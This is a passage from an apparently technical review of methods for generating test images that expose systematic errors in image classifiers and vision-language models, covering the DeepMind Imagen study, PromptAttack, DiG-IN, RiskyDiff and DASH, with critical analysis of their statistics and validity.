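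*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that makes one picture per attempt, with no search to improve it. LATTE encodes a seed image and a real image from another class, moves a fixed part of the way from the first to the second (at most half) and decodes the result. On ImageNet, it produced and tested 10,000 pictures in 51 to 54 seconds on a single machine. At that rate, one attempt at every ordered pair would take about an hour and a half. A billion searches would not be feasible, but 1,000 LATTE attempts at each pair, about a billion in total, would take about two months.

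Duan and colleagues also reran SINVAD and Mimicry on two classifiers designed in 2014 and 2015, which could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They started from 100 photographs that the classifier classified correctly and used each tool to make 10,000 variants of each photograph. SINVAD changed the answer at least once for 42% to 44% of the photographs, Mimicry for 98% and LATTE for all of them. A hundred photographs can represent at most 100 of the 1,000 source classes, so this experiment still falls far short of testing every pair.

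A changed answer is also weaker evidence than a confusion. Duan and colleagues say they treat it as a sign that the classifier is too sensitive to small changes, not as a definite error. They used a separate neural network to check that the pictures stayed close to the originals, but that comparison can't show whether a person would still see the source class. A picture halfway between a wolf and a husky may be close to both. If LATTE ran for two months and only one attempt in a thousand changed the answer, a person would still have a million pictures to check.

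## Generating photographs from class names and describing the errors: the DeepMind study of 2022

SINVAD, Mimicry and LATTE return pictures, and a person has to look at them to work out what misled the classifier. With a text-to-image model, a tester can describe a suspected cause in the prompt and see whether the confusion becomes more common. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) developed a largely automatic way of doing this at the AI company DeepMind, which they present as a proof of concept in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*.

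### From a class name to a description

The procedure uses the classifier's answers but not its internals, and it needs no photographs of the class. It goes as follows:

1. Generate many images from a prompt that gives only the class name, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)."
2. Run the classifier on them and keep the images it gets wrong. Their share is the baseline error rate.
3. Sort these errors by the class that the classifier answered, and group similar images within each class.
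4. Have a captioning model, which describes images in words, write a description of each group.
5. Generate new images from each description and compare their error rate with the baseline.
6. Shorten the descriptions that raise the error rate, and test the shorter versions.

Wiles and colleagues generated the images with Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google. The word in brackets helps to separate the insect from other meanings of "fly". It comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. To get more varied images, the researchers turned down the setting that controls how closely Imagen follows the prompt.

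To group the images, the researchers used a separate network to turn each one into a list of numbers. They linked two images if the cosine similarity of their lists was above 0.85, where 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. Each set of linked images formed a group. A captioning model called Flamingo then continued the original prompt for each image in the group, so the class name always stayed in the description. Flamingo's only guidance was three example pictures with human-written captions. The procedure then combined the sentences that best fitted the whole group.

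In the paper's running example, the description of a group of flies has one sentence each for the blurred background, the sharp focus on the fly, the yellow flower under it and the green behind it. Step 6 tests each sentence alone and then removes adjectives, which leaves "it is on a flower".

A description *z* of images of the source class *y* is interesting if it makes errors much more likely:

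P(answer ≠ *y* | *y* and *z*) ≫ P(answer ≠ *y* | *y*)

A tester who is worried about one particular target class *t* can look for a description that satisfies this instead:

P(answer = *t* | *y* and *z*) ≫ P(answer = *t* | *y*)

Nobody knows these probabilities for all the fly photographs in the world, so Imagen's output stands in for them on both sides.

Wiles and colleagues wanted to ignore trivial mistakes, such as confusing one kind of crab with another. They word their rule in different ways, but in the clearest version, an answer counts as an error only if the classifier's three highest-scoring classes include neither the true class nor any class under the same parent in WordNet. The rule uses distance in WordNet's tree of words as a rough measure of severity, so it would also ignore a dangerous confusion between closely related classes.

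### Flies on flowers and crayfish in nets

For the main experiment, Wiles and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They picked three source classes at random (Persian cat, fly and crayfish) and the target classes by hand. They generated images until the classifier had labelled 20 as the target class. The last column below is calculated from this stopping rule and their rates.

| Source → target | Words added to the prompt | Any error | Confusion with target | Images needed |
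|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat → snow leopard | none | 0.11% | 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
| | "the background is green" | 0.64% (6×) | 0.0032% (14×) | 625,000 |
| fly → bee | none | 0.48% | 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| | "it is on a flower" | 4.11% (9×) | 0.72% (497×) | 2,800 |
| crayfish → chainlink fence | none | 0.93% | 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| | "it is in a net" | 6.31% (7×) | 1.73% (3,721×) | 1,200 |

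The classifier made none of the three confusions on ImageNet's own test photographs, so an ordinary test set would have missed them. At an error rate of 0.72%, even a set of 50 photographs that all showed flies on flowers would have a 70% chance of containing no fly that the classifier mistook for a bee.

People picked the targets by hand, which matters to anyone hoping to find pairs that nobody has listed. Among the Persian cats, "lynx" made up 87.3% of the classifier's errors. "Snow leopard" made up about one in 500 of the errors, and the procedure found a description for it because a person had set it to keep generating images until it had enough examples of that error. A tester who hadn't thought to target "bee" might generate 100,000 images of flies and get 480 errors, of which one or two would be labelled "bee".

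The procedure can also run without a chosen target, since step 3 already sorts the errors by answer. Wiles and colleagues list 36 more pairs that they say were found automatically. The classifier labelled flying robins as hummingbirds in 7.35% of images, up from 0.0032%, and lighthouses on a small island at the horizon as submarines in 12.5%, up from 0.041%. In some of the other pairs, the images are arguably misleading. When the prompt for an airliner mentioned seats in the foreground, the classifier answered "minibus" for 3.05% of the images, and a person shown a row of seats might do the same.

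### What 20 errors can measure

Stopping at a fixed number of errors gives every rate about the same relative precision, however rare the confusion is. With 20 errors, the true rate for Imagen's pictures lies between about 0.6 and 1.5 times the reported one, at 95% confidence. The increases in the table are far too large to be due to chance. Wiles and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the test ten times for flies and crayfish, stopping at 10 errors or 20,000 images. The longer prompts gave average confusion rates of 0.58% and 2.09%, close to the original figures, and the short prompts produced no confusions.

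This precision requires a very large number of images. The six rows of the table total more than 15 million, about twelve times as many as ImageNet's training set, not counting images generated for unsuccessful descriptions. For each description, Wiles and colleagues used 20 machines, each with eight TPU v4 chips, which are Google's processors for neural networks.

The multipliers are less impressive than they look, because they depend on how often Imagen generates a fly on a flower when the prompt doesn't mention a flower. Assuming that flies on flowers look alike whichever prompt produced them, the classifier also takes 0.72% of those in the baseline images for bees. If they make up a share *s* of the baseline images, they add *s* × 0.72% to the baseline error rate. That rate is only 0.0014% in total, so *s* can be at most about 0.2%, which means Imagen hardly ever put a fly on a flower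 unless the prompt mentioned a flower. In a photo collection where one fly in fifty sits on a flower, a classifier with the same 0.72% error rate would show an increase of at most 50 times.

The confusion rate with the longer prompt is therefore the more useful figure. A user can act on a rate of 0.72% for a recognisable subgroup, while "497 times more likely" mostly reflects how rarely the baseline prompt produced that subgroup.

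### Other generators and real photographs

To check whether the confusions came from the flowers and nets or from some quirk of Imagen's pictures, Wiles and colleagues generated 30 images for each of four prompts with DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model from OpenAI. The ResNet-50 labeled none of the 30 flies as bees with the plain prompt and nine of 30 with the flower, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (two-sided *p* ≈ 0.002 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Adding the net raised the number of crayfish images labeled as chainlink fences from zero to four.

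In the same check, the classifier got 12 of the 30 plain DALL·E 2 flies wrong, or 40%, compared with 0.48% of Imagen's, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the generator. Wiles and colleagues suggest that DALL·E 2's images may be of lower quality or less typical. They also show images that Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, made from the same descriptions, but too few to establish an error rate.

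Wiles and colleagues then replaced the generator with Google Image Search and collected 30 photographs for each of "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net". The classifier labelled two of the "fly on flower" photographs as bees and four of the "crayfish in net" photographs as chainlink fences, but made neither error on the "fly" and "crayfish" photographs. They conclude that the failures extend to real photographs, which may well be right, but these counts can't establish it alone. Fisher's test gives p-values of about 0.49 for the flies and 0.11 for the crayfish, so differences of this size would often arise by chance.

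A larger check in an appendix to *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* is more convincing for a few pairs and less so for the rest. For each prompt in their list of 36 further pairs, the researchers downloaded the first 100 search results and ran five ResNet-50s on them. Six pairs showed any confusion with the target class:

| Source → target | Words added | Generated, before | Generated, after | Google, before | Google, after |
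|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin → hummingbird | flying | 0.0032% | 7.35% | 1.10% | 10.31% |
| African chameleon → agama | holding a stick; orange and white | 0.15% | 1.01% | 1.70% | 4.35% |
| scorpion → crayfish | on a person's hand | 0.0042% | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.67% |
| lighthouse → submarine | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% | 12.5% | 0.38% | 2.68% |
| jeep → snowplow | parked in the snow | 0.30% | 17.86% | 5.84% | 21.89% |
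| lighter → candle | with a flame coming out | 5.37% | 41.67% | 0.65% | 2.63% |

All six rates rose, although the change for scorpions is well within the variation between the five networks. The increases on photographs were roughly three- to ninefold, much smaller than most on generated images. One would expect this if ordinary photographs of robins already include some in flight.

The other 30 pairs showed no confusion with the target on either set of photographs. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to a lack of images, which is plausible for bananas mistaken for toucans, since this happened in only 0.047% of the generated images even with the longer prompt. But for 12 of the 30 pairs, the longer prompt gave a confusion rate above 3% on generated images. At such a rate, 100 photographs would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one confusion. The classifier mistook 41.67% of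 the generated white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs and 75% of the generated white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls. At those rates, 100 matching photographs would be expected to produce dozens of confusions. Either the search returned few pictures that matched the description, or the confusions occur mainly in generated images, and someone would have to look at the photographs to find out which.

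### Collections of generated failures

To produce many failures, Wiles and colleagues started from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that other researchers had collected because classifiers tend to get them wrong. Flamingo described each photograph in at most two sentences. Imagen then generated up to 1,000 new images from each description, and the researchers kept up to ten that the classifier got wrong.

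They did this for a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and for a vision transformer with 80%. A vision transformer, or ViT, is a newer design that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to compare with which. The ResNet-50 gave 28,180 failures and the ViT 11,397. The researchers then trained four more networks of each design, changing only the random starting settings, and counted how often the true class was missing from each network's top three answers:

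| Failures collected from | Error rate of other ResNet-50s | Error rate of other ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-50 | 62–68% | 19–20% |
| one ViT | 81% | 74–75% |

Most failures of a ResNet-50 therefore come from its design and training data, and retraining the same network won't remove them. Changing the design helps much more. With "it is on a flower" in the prompt, two ViTs also confused flies with bees far less often than the ResNet-50, in 0.023% and 0.0027% of the images compared with 0.72%. Both ViTs still made the mistake more often on flowers than off them, by factors of 114 and 13.5. In a wider comparison of ImageNet classifiers, those first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes failed least often on the two collections. All these designs date from 2020 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to the best classifiers of 2026.

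Wiles and colleagues traced some of the failures to the training photographs. A ViT had labelled a picture of a mushroom "snail". The ten training images whose representations in the network were most similar to the picture's were all of snails. Like the picture, they showed a human hand and a grassy background, which the most similar mushroom images lacked. Similarly, a white net led to a butterfly being labelled "spider", and snow under a blue sky led to a flagpole being labelled "ski".

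Training a ViT on 80% of the ViT collection of failures, mixed with ordinary ImageNet photographs, raised its accuracy on the remaining 20% from 5.6% to 88.1% and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by only half a percentage point. But the held-out images came from the same generator, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network makes fewer such mistakes on photographs. Tian and colleagues' repair of the bat and glove confusion used real photographs and had a much smaller effect.

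### Does the picture show a fly?

All these rates depend on the assumption that an image generated from a prompt for a fly shows a fly. To check how often Imagen's images don't match the prompt, Wiles and colleagues generated ten images for each of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A and inspected them. Of the 2,000 images, 3.95% did not show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from the wrong WordNet family. They conclude that the generator is generally reliable, and only one class, porcupine, was systematically wrong.

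An average of 1.45% would be low enough for most purposes, but it is higher than any baseline error rate in the main experiment and close to the 1.73% for crayfish in nets. If Imagen sometimes draws a bee when asked for a fly on a flower, "bee" is the correct label. The rate must be lower for some classes, however. An image of the wrong object would nearly always count as an error, and the total error rate for plain Persian cats was only 0.11%, so Imagen must draw those cats correctly almost every time.

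For flies on flowers, the ViT results are stronger evidence against the objection than the inspection is. If most of the images behind the 0.72% had shown real bees, the ViTs, like any good classifier, should have labelled them as bees too, giving a similar rate. The better of the two labelled only about one image in 37,000 as a bee, so most of the ResNet-50's confusions were probably genuine.

A similar comparison suggests that at least four fifths of the images in the ResNet-50 collection are valid, since the ViTs ranked the true class in their top three for about that share. It doesn't give the same support for the ViT collection, because every other network failed on about three quarters or more of those images. Some of them may be hard to classify, and others may show the wrong thing. Selecting images that a classifier got wrong also picks out the generator's mistakes, so the share of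 wrong images in such a collection can be far higher than 1.45%.

Pictures of crayfish in nets raise a different problem, because they contain both a crayfish and a mesh, and the classifier has to give one answer. Wiles and colleagues describe the fault as an inability to identify which object is the main subject. This is a weakness in a program that has to report the crayfish, but it differs from labelling the crayfish itself as a fence.

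### Generated images are easier

When a prompt gives only the class name, Imagen tends to produce a textbook example. The ResNet-50 misclassified 0.11% of the generated Persian cats, 0.48% of the flies and 0.93% of the crayfish. On ImageNet's test photographs of the same classes, its error rates were 16%, 8% and 18%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen's images may be more typical and conservative than real photographs.

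Bad labels could explain part of the gap. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check the 13,450 validation images of wild animals in ImageNet, who found that 12.3% had the wrong label. That is about 1,650 images, nearly ten times as many as the organisers' own spot check suggests for the whole validation set. Of the images labelled as centipedes, 60% showed something else, mostly millipedes and furry caterpillars. If flies and crayfish are average, about six of the 50 photographs in each class have a wrong label. The ResNet-50's error rates for these classes correspond to four and nine mistakes in 50. The experts did not check domestic breeds, so their figures can't account for the gap on Persian cats, which is proportionally the widest.

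More recent work also finds that classes are easier to tell apart in generated images than in real photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports on ResNet-50s trained only on generated images. One trained on images from the generator Qwen classified 97.9% of new Qwen images correctly, while a ResNet-50 trained and tested on real ImageNet photographs reached only 73.0%. The Qwen-trained model classified only 9.9% of real photographs correctly, because its training images differed from the test images.

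Errors on generated images may still be somewhat useful as a guide. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that, for classifiers trained on generated images of eight ImageNet classes, all big cats and bears, the error on generated images at least indicated the direction of the error on real ones. This result only indirectly supports comparing confusion rates for a classifier trained on photographs, because it concerns overall error in classifiers trained on generated images.

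The risk formula therefore can't use Imagen's 0.72% as the confusion rate for flies on flowers in real use. DALL·E 2 gave 30% for the same description, and the photographs from Google gave two in 30. Flowers make the confusion more likely in all three sources, but the highest rate is about forty times the lowest.

### Cats in the snow

The procedure can describe only the failures that occur among its baseline images, and Imagen seldom generates unusual scenes unless prompted to. For Persian cats, the best description the procedure found was "the background is green". Wiles and colleagues then tried their own guess, that the cat "is walking in the snow". The rate of confusion with snow leopards rose to 0.016%, five times the rate with a green background, and the share of images with any error rose from 0.64% to 8.15%. The automatic search missed snow despite having millions of cat pictures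 to work with, although a person who knows what a snow leopard is would think of it at once.

The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their approach can show that failures exist but can't prove that none remain. They also point out that Imagen gets some frequencies badly wrong. Only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, yet 9% of a sample of Imagen's crayfish images contained a blue one, so the search will focus too much on blue crayfish and too little on whatever Imagen generates too rarely. Captions also limit the method, because some failures are hard to put into words. The classifier mistook one crayfish for a chainlink fence for a reason that was obvious to the researchers, but Flamingo's caption described only the animal's colour, antennae and position.

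One way around the problem is to list the conditions in advance. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) call the DeepMind study's computing needs enormous and test a search that needs less computing. They chose five attributes of a dog picture: weather, place, time of day, colour and viewpoint. Removing impossible cases, such as snow inside a house, left 1,032 combinations. Their program generates images for one combination, measures the classifier's accuracy and uses all the results so far to choose the next combination. A second network discards images that don't match the prompt.

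After about 300 trials, the program had found all 103 of the combinations with the lowest accuracy, where random choice would have found about 30. Testing every combination took only around 200 hours on a graphics processor. Rare scenes, such as dogs in the snow, are tested because the list of combinations includes them. But someone has to think of the attributes first. The classifier in this experiment also only had to decide whether a picture showed a dog, so the search identified the conditions that cause errors but not which class the dog would be mistaken for.

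## Searching descriptions and steering the generator: PromptAttack, DiG-IN and RiskyDiff

With a plain prompt, the DeepMind procedure used almost all of its computation on images that the classifier labelled correctly. Other researchers have tried two ways to reduce this waste. One is to plan the descriptions so that unusual scenes get as many images as common ones. The other is to adjust the generator's inputs to make the classifier more likely to mislabel each image.

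### PromptAttack: planning the descriptions

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, a tool developed at Bosch. An expert first lists attributes of the conditions in which the classifier has to work, with a few possible values for each. PromptAttack combines these values into prompts such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", generates 16 images from each prompt with Stable Diffusion and runs the classifier on them. To look for a particular confusion, it ranks the prompts by the median softmax score of the target class.

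Metzen and colleagues use the median because a few images that show the wrong thing hardly affect it. But the median also hides confusions that affect fewer than half of the images. If a classifier confidently labels seven of 16 pedestrians as bins and gets the other nine right, the median score for "bin" is close to zero.

Testing every combination of values soon becomes expensive. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing, a method borrowed from software engineering, relies on the fact that many failures depend on only one or two attributes. The 16 combinations in this invented example, one per cell, include every pair of values:

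| Weather | Front view | Rear view | Side view | View from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | red, small, city | blue, large, field | white, huge, forest | black, medium, beach |
| rainy | blue, medium, forest | red, huge, beach | black, large, city | white, small, field |
| snowy | white, large, beach | black, small, forest | red, medium, field | blue, huge, city |
| foggy | black, huge, field | white, medium, city | blue, small, beach | red, large, forest |

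Snow occurs once with each viewpoint, colour, size and background, and the same is true of every other value. No smaller set would cover every pair, because weather and viewpoint alone make 16 pairs. However, the table includes only a quarter of the possible triples. A classifier that fails only on red cars on snowy beaches, one of the missing triples, would pass all 16 tests.

For their main experiment, Metzen and colleagues therefore covered every triple of attribute values. The five attributes had 4, 4, 13, 6 and 15 values, which make 18,720 combinations, but 1,230 of these were enough to cover every triple. That is close to the minimum, since the three largest attributes alone make 1,170 triples. At 16 images per combination, the search used 19,680 images.

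In a test with pictures of cars, planning the prompts spread the images much more evenly across combinations of colour, background and car type. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and another 40,000 from prompts that each named one of 100 combinations. They identified the combination in each image with CLIP, a pair of networks that represent images and texts as comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. The rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the images from the plain prompt and at least 0.5% of those from the planned prompts. A perfectly even spread would give each combination 1%.

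### Planted errors and orange minivans

Metzen and colleagues tested whether PromptAttack finds real errors by planting errors in a simple classifier. The classifier compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck" and predicts the class whose text is closer. To plant an error on red vans in forests, for example, they added one text about a red car, one about a car with a forest background and one about a van. The closer an image was to all three texts, the more likely the classifier was to predict "truck".

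They did this for 20 combinations and ranked all 100 subgroups with PromptAttack each time. With 16 or more images per subgroup, the planted error ranked at or near the top. Even crude images worked well. Two newer versions of Stable Diffusion did much worse than version 1.5, apparently because they followed the prompts less faithfully. These results are good evidence that PromptAttack can identify a bad subgroup once it has tested it, but weaker evidence that it can find unexpected errors, since the planted errors came from the same list of attributes that it searched.

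The main experiment looked for minivans that ImageNet classifiers take for other vehicles. Metzen and colleagues tested five classifiers, with designs from 2014 to 2022, and excluded the classes closest to "minivan" in WordNet. The table gives the highest score for each target class in any of the five:

| Target class | Description of the minivan | Classifier | Median score of target |
|---|---|---|---|
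| pickup | front view, sunny, people in the background | VGG16 | 0.344 |
| police van | front view, large, green, lightning, house | ResNet-50 | 0.323 |
| snowplow | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | VGG16 | 0.317 |
| moving van | rear view, large, yellow, foggy field | ViT-L/32 | 0.216 |
| amphibious vehicle | centre view, small, red, foggy river | ViT-B/16 | 0.124 |

These are softmax scores rather than confusion rates. For the orange minivan in the snow, Metzen and colleagues also counted how often the classifiers answered "snowplow". VGG16 did so for 25% of the images, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 for 300 of 1,000. Changing only one attribute of a plain minivan did not mislead the transformer. They attribute the confusion to snowplows being orange and standing in front of snowy forests more often than minivans, and to the rear view not showing that the plough is missing.

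ConvNeXt-B, the newest of the five, labelled only 1% of the same pictures as snowplows. As with the vision transformers and the flies, this suggests that most of the pictures do show minivans. But ConvNeXt-B did much worse on photographs. Metzen and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a public index of billions of captioned images from the web, and selected 16 photographs that matched the description. ConvNeXt-B labelled six of them as snowplows, and the worst two classifiers labelled eight. Even with so few photographs, six out of 16 is far above 1%, so a low confusion rate on generated images doesn't show that a classifier is safe. Metzen and colleagues didn't test photographs of ordinary minivans for comparison, so we can't tell how much the snow and the colour contributed.

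A second experiment looked for errors like the one Google Photos made in 2015, when it labelled Black people as gorillas. Metzen and colleagues took two classifiers with about 21,000 classes and searched for pictures of people that scored higher for "ape" than for ImageNet's class for humans. The human class scored higher for most subgroups, but in some, "ape" scored higher on up to 25% of the images. Many of the worst subgroups involved elderly African men in one classifier and young Arab women in the other. The researchers ignored the scores of all other classes, so these rates don't show how often the full classifiers would answer "ape". Because the group at risk can change from one classifier to the next, a list of offensive errors found in one product may miss those in another.

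In both experiments, people chose the source and target classes, and PromptAttack found the circumstances in which the classifier mistook one for the other. Testing more target classes would take little extra work, because the same 19,680 minivan images could be scored against all 999 other classes. Covering every source class, however, would take about 20 million images and attributes that suit each class. Metzen and colleagues also point out that the generator may be unable to depict some groups of people.

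### SD-NAE: changing one word

The second approach uses gradients instead of a list of attributes. Gradients measure how a small change to each of a network's inputs would affect its output. A text-to-image generator and a classifier are both neural networks, so a program can connect them and calculate how to change the generator's inputs to make a wrong answer more likely. This requires access to the classifier's internals, which PromptAttack doesn't need.

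*SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents perhaps the simplest version. Stable Diffusion converts each word of a prompt into an embedding. SD-NAE starts with a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat" and changes only the embedding of "cat", in up to 20 small steps. The changes have to stay small, or the picture may stop showing a cat.

Lin and colleagues made 200 attempts to fool a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, starting from pictures that it classified correctly. In 43.5% of the attempts, at least one step produced a picture that the classifier got wrong and that still showed the right class. When they changed the starting noise instead of the word, only 10% succeeded. They judged the pictures themselves and had chosen ten easily recognised classes, such as broccoli and jellyfish, so the success rate may not hold for the rest of ImageNet. SD-NAE can aim for a chosen target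 class, but the 43.5% includes any wrong answer, whether or not it was the target.

### DiG-IN: images on which two classifiers disagree

SD-NAE depends on small changes and human inspection to keep its pictures valid. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, bring in a second classifier. Their method takes two classifiers, *f* and *g*, and a chosen class, and looks for an image that maximises

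*f*'s softmax score for the class − *g*'s softmax score for the class

Both classifiers give a high score to a typical picture of the class and a low score to a picture that looks nothing like it, so the difference is small in both cases. The search therefore favors unusual pictures that only *f* assigns to the class.

DiG-IN starts with random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion's sampling that adds no randomness, so the starting noise and the prompt's text embeddings determine the picture. It then adjusts both by gradient over 15 rounds, with a separate copy of the text embeddings for each of the 25 denoising steps. Gradients can produce faint pixel patterns that fool a classifier without changing what a person sees, so DiG-IN averages the gradient over 16 random crops of the picture with noise added to avoid them.

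The most interesting results come from a comparison between an ImageNet classifier built from CLIP, which compares images with the class names, and a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The CLIP classifier assigned:

- waffles to "waffle iron";
- stone arch bridges to "steel arch bridge";
- spoons on wooden tables to "wooden spoon";
- pictures containing the words "space bar", in front of a view of outer space, to "space bar".

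In each case, the picture matches parts of the class name without showing the intended object. Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B for similar images and found some that caused the same mistakes. They found many examples for the bridges and spoons, but few for the space bar. The ConvNeXt also gave some real waffle images a high "waffle iron" score.

Only the bridge error is clearly a confusion between two ImageNet classes, since a stone arch bridge belongs under "viaduct". The CLIP classifier labelled seven of ImageNet's 50 viaduct validation images (14%) as steel arch bridges, so an ordinary confusion matrix would have revealed the error. The generated images help explain it. When Augustin and colleagues edited images of misclassified bridges until the classifier predicted "viaduct", the shape of the arch changed, so the classifier seems to rely on shape rather than material. A confusion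 matrix could not reveal the waffle error, because ImageNet has no waffle class and the matrix therefore has no row for it.

In DiG-IN, a person chooses the target class and the search finds what gets mistaken for it. A tester could make "bin" the target and see whether any of the pictures show pedestrians. But the search can't find a mistake that both classifiers make, because the difference between their scores would be close to zero. This is a serious gap, because the DeepMind researchers found that classifiers share many failures. A disagreement also doesn't show which classifier is wrong. A ConvNeXt labeled some pictures of empty wine glasses "goblet" and a vision transformer labeled them "red wine", and Augustin and colleagues count both answers as mistakes.

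### RiskyDiff: more errors, with a check on the class

A method that steers a generator towards images the classifier gets wrong can succeed by generating an object of a different class. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with RiskyDiff, which they describe in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*. They define risk as the share of generated images that the classifier gets wrong, regardless of severity, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as mistaking a pedestrian for a bin.

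RiskyDiff uses Stable unCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion that takes an image embedding as well as a text embedding. To generate a difficult picture of a cat, it proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the CLIP embeddings of the cat photographs in the validation set, and take the mean and variance of each number in them.
2. Draw a new embedding at random from the bell-shaped distribution with those means and variances. It should correspond to a plausible cat that isn't in the data.
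3. Screen the embedding with a small network, trained on the validation images to predict from an embedding whether the classifier will make a mistake. Draw again until it predicts one.
4. Generate a picture from random noise, using the image embedding and the text embedding of "cat" as conditions.
5. At every denoising step, estimate what the finished picture will look like and calculate a guidance score. Adjust the step in the direction that raises this score.

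The guidance score has two parts:

score = loss(classifier's answer, cat) + *λ* × (picture's embedding · embedding of "cat")

The loss is high when the classifier gives "cat" a low softmax score, so raising the loss makes a mistake more likely. The second part, the conformity score, is the dot product of the two CLIP embeddings, which is high when the picture matches the word. Yu and colleagues set *λ* to 0.0001. A second setting, the guidance strength, determines the size of each step.

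They compared RiskyDiff with AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff, two earlier methods that also steer a diffusion model but use only the class label to keep the picture on its subject. The table gives the share of generated images that a ResNet-50 got wrong:

| Data set | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff | RiskyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 44.1% | 78.5% |
| ImageNet | 65.1% | 12.5% | 71.5% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 31.2% | 16.4% | 56.9% |
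| NICO++ (objects in varied surroundings) | 38.6% | 16.5% | 40.2% |

RiskyDiff had the highest error rate for all four classifiers tested on each data set, although its lead over AdvDiffuser was often small. Yu and colleagues wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser because its code was not public. They also doubled RiskyDiff's guidance strength for PACS, which probably explains some of its large lead there.

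Like SINVAD's escape rate, the error rate depends heavily on the search settings. On NICO++, the same ResNet-50 got 6.9% of the images wrong at a guidance strength of 0.1, 40.2% at 10 and 73.8% at 50. Above a strength of 20, many more images stopped looking like the intended class, and one series of airplanes looked increasingly strange. Raising *λ* from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the error rate from 40.2% to 15.9%.

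It is unclear how many of RiskyDiff's pictures are valid. Yu and colleagues inspected pictures themselves and show examples in which AdvDiffuser's "cats" look like tigers while RiskyDiff's still look like cats, but they didn't ask people to rate a sample. The conformity score can't show how many are valid either, because it depends on CLIP, which might well match a picture of a waffle to the label "waffle iron".

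They also checked the labels indirectly, by adding the generated images to the training data under their intended classes and retraining the classifiers. If many of the labels were wrong, accuracy should fall. On PACS, they trained on paintings and tested on the other three styles. RiskyDiff's images raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.7% to 81.4%, while AdvDiffuser's lowered it to 74.2% and unguided Stable unCLIP images lowered it to 74.4%. This suggests that most of RiskyDiff's images have usable labels. The evidence from CIFAR-100 is weaker. RiskyDiff's images raised accuracy from 78.4% to 79.7%, but unguided images raised it to 79.4%, so most of the gain came from having more images.

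On ImageNet, a vision transformer also misclassified 39% of the pictures made for the ResNet-50, compared with 29.7% of AdvDiffuser's. On NICO++, the figure was only 6.4%, slightly lower than for either earlier method. The study is recent, but the classifier designs it tests all date from 2020 or earlier.

RiskyDiff requires the tester to choose the source class but doesn't aim for a particular target class, because any wrong answer raises the loss. The wrong labels are easy to record afterwards. In the published examples, the ResNet-50 labels a gorilla as a black-and-white colobus monkey and a cat as a tiger. A search that accepts any mistake will probably find the easiest ones first, and these are often harmless confusions between similar classes. Yu and colleagues generated 20 images per ImageNet class, which can cover at most 20 of the 999 possible targets for each class.

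### DASH: models without a label set

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. They have no fixed label set, so there is no list of class pairs to work through. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) instead ask yes-or-no questions, such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?", and look for images without a leopard that get the answer "yes". This error is called an object hallucination.

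DASH steers a diffusion model much as DiG-IN does, with an object detector, a network that finds named objects in pictures, in place of the second classifier. The search minimises

−log P(model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The first term is small when the model predicts "leopard", and the second is small when the detector finds no leopard. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be to generate an image of a leopard.

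DASH then uses the generated picture only as a search query. For each object, it starts with 50 scenes suggested by a language model and steers a picture from each. It retrieves 20 similar images per picture from ReLAION-5B, another index of web images, and keeps those in which the detector doesn't find the object but which still get a "yes". For each of these, it retrieves 50 more similar images to see whether the mistake recurs, and groups the images where it does.

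For 380 objects and three models, DASH found more than 19,000 groups with about 950,000 images. These totals include results from a simpler version that searches with the language model's written suggestions and skips the steering. For the model PaliGemma, steering found 3,895 groups, compared with 1,892 for the written suggestions. Steering also found stranger mistakes. Besides waterfalls mistaken for dams, which a person might guess, the search turned up cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. PaliGemma also wrongly detected leopards in pictures of beads.

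The evidence that these mistakes are genuine is much stronger than for RiskyDiff. Augustin and colleagues checked ten of PaliGemma's images for each object and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, leaving 87% as clear errors. PaliGemma's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Across 11 versions of the question, it answered "yes" for 71.6% of the images on average, but for 31% when the wording was close to a question used in its training.

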